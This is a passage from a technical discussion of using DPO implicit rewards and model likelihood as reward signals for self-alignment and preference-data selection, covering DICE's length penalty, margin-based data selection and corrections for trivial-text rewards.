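Chen and colleagues built that dataset to train the model further without new labels from people or other models. Their method, DICE, samples 16 responses to each prompt, labels the one with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the lowest as rejected, then runs DPO on the new pairs.

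Without a correction, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for each character and searches for the strength that brings the average difference closest to zero. At 0.023 per character, the difference was −21. The penalty mattered a great deal to the trained model (these runs used only the new pairs, starting from Zephyr 7B with a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2):

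| Length penalty | Win rate | Average length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 876 |

Two rounds with added pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the original DPO training, raised Zephyr to 20.7% and a Llama 3 8B model from 18.2% to 27.6%. There was no steady improvement beyond three rounds.

Lin and colleagues had less success with a similar loop on Gemma 2B. Two rounds with DPO's reward as the judge raised the win rate from 10.1% to 11.1%, while an explicit reward model raised it to 13.9%. If their loop had no length penalty, that may explain part of the difference from DICE, which gained less than a point without one.

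Using ORPO's score in the same way would require its own length penalty. DICE's penalty strength can't be reused because s is on a different scale, and one would first have to measure whether s favors longer or shorter responses. Repeatedly selecting responses with high ℓ would also reinforce stock phrasing each round, and a length penalty wouldn't prevent that.

Implicit rewards can also be used to select training data from existing pairs. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward margins, arguing that these produce the largest gradients. Across four datasets, training on this subset beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. The method also worked without length normalisation.

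This is nearly the opposite of cleaning a dataset by discarding disagreements. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin, so pairs the reward misorders come first. Their gradient argument assumes that margins are not negative, and a negative margin may mean either a hard pair or a wrong label. Selecting the lowest margins in a noisy dataset could therefore collect many of the mislabeled pairs. With ORPO's score, it would also collect pairs whose chosen response merely contains rare names or unusual wording.

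### A model's own likelihood as a reward

These methods all use DPO's reward, but other work uses the policy's likelihood alone. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) uses ℓ as the reward in a method for passing preferences on to small language models. Its derivation treats text generation as a series of decisions and finds the reward that would make the model's choices optimal. When the rewards for individual tokens are added up, most terms cancel, leaving the log probability of the response plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Dividing by length then gives ℓ. ORPO's score would rank responses in the same order as ℓ on the same model.

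A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a stronger claim, that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model derivable from its outputs. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations. That is a reasonable approximation for SFT on carefully chosen responses, but a poor one for web text, where a phrase may be probable only because many people use it.

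*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a problem with training a model on such a reward. If the reward for each token is its log probability, the most probable token always gets the highest reward, so training drives the model towards trivial text. Using the reward to pick from 16 samples is less risky, because a trivial response can be picked only if the model has already generated it. The proposed correction combines the probabilities of two models, a generalist and a specialist fine-tuned on good examples from the field in question. For an ORPO model, the nearest equivalent would be to use its base model as a reference when scoring, which would require a second forward pass.
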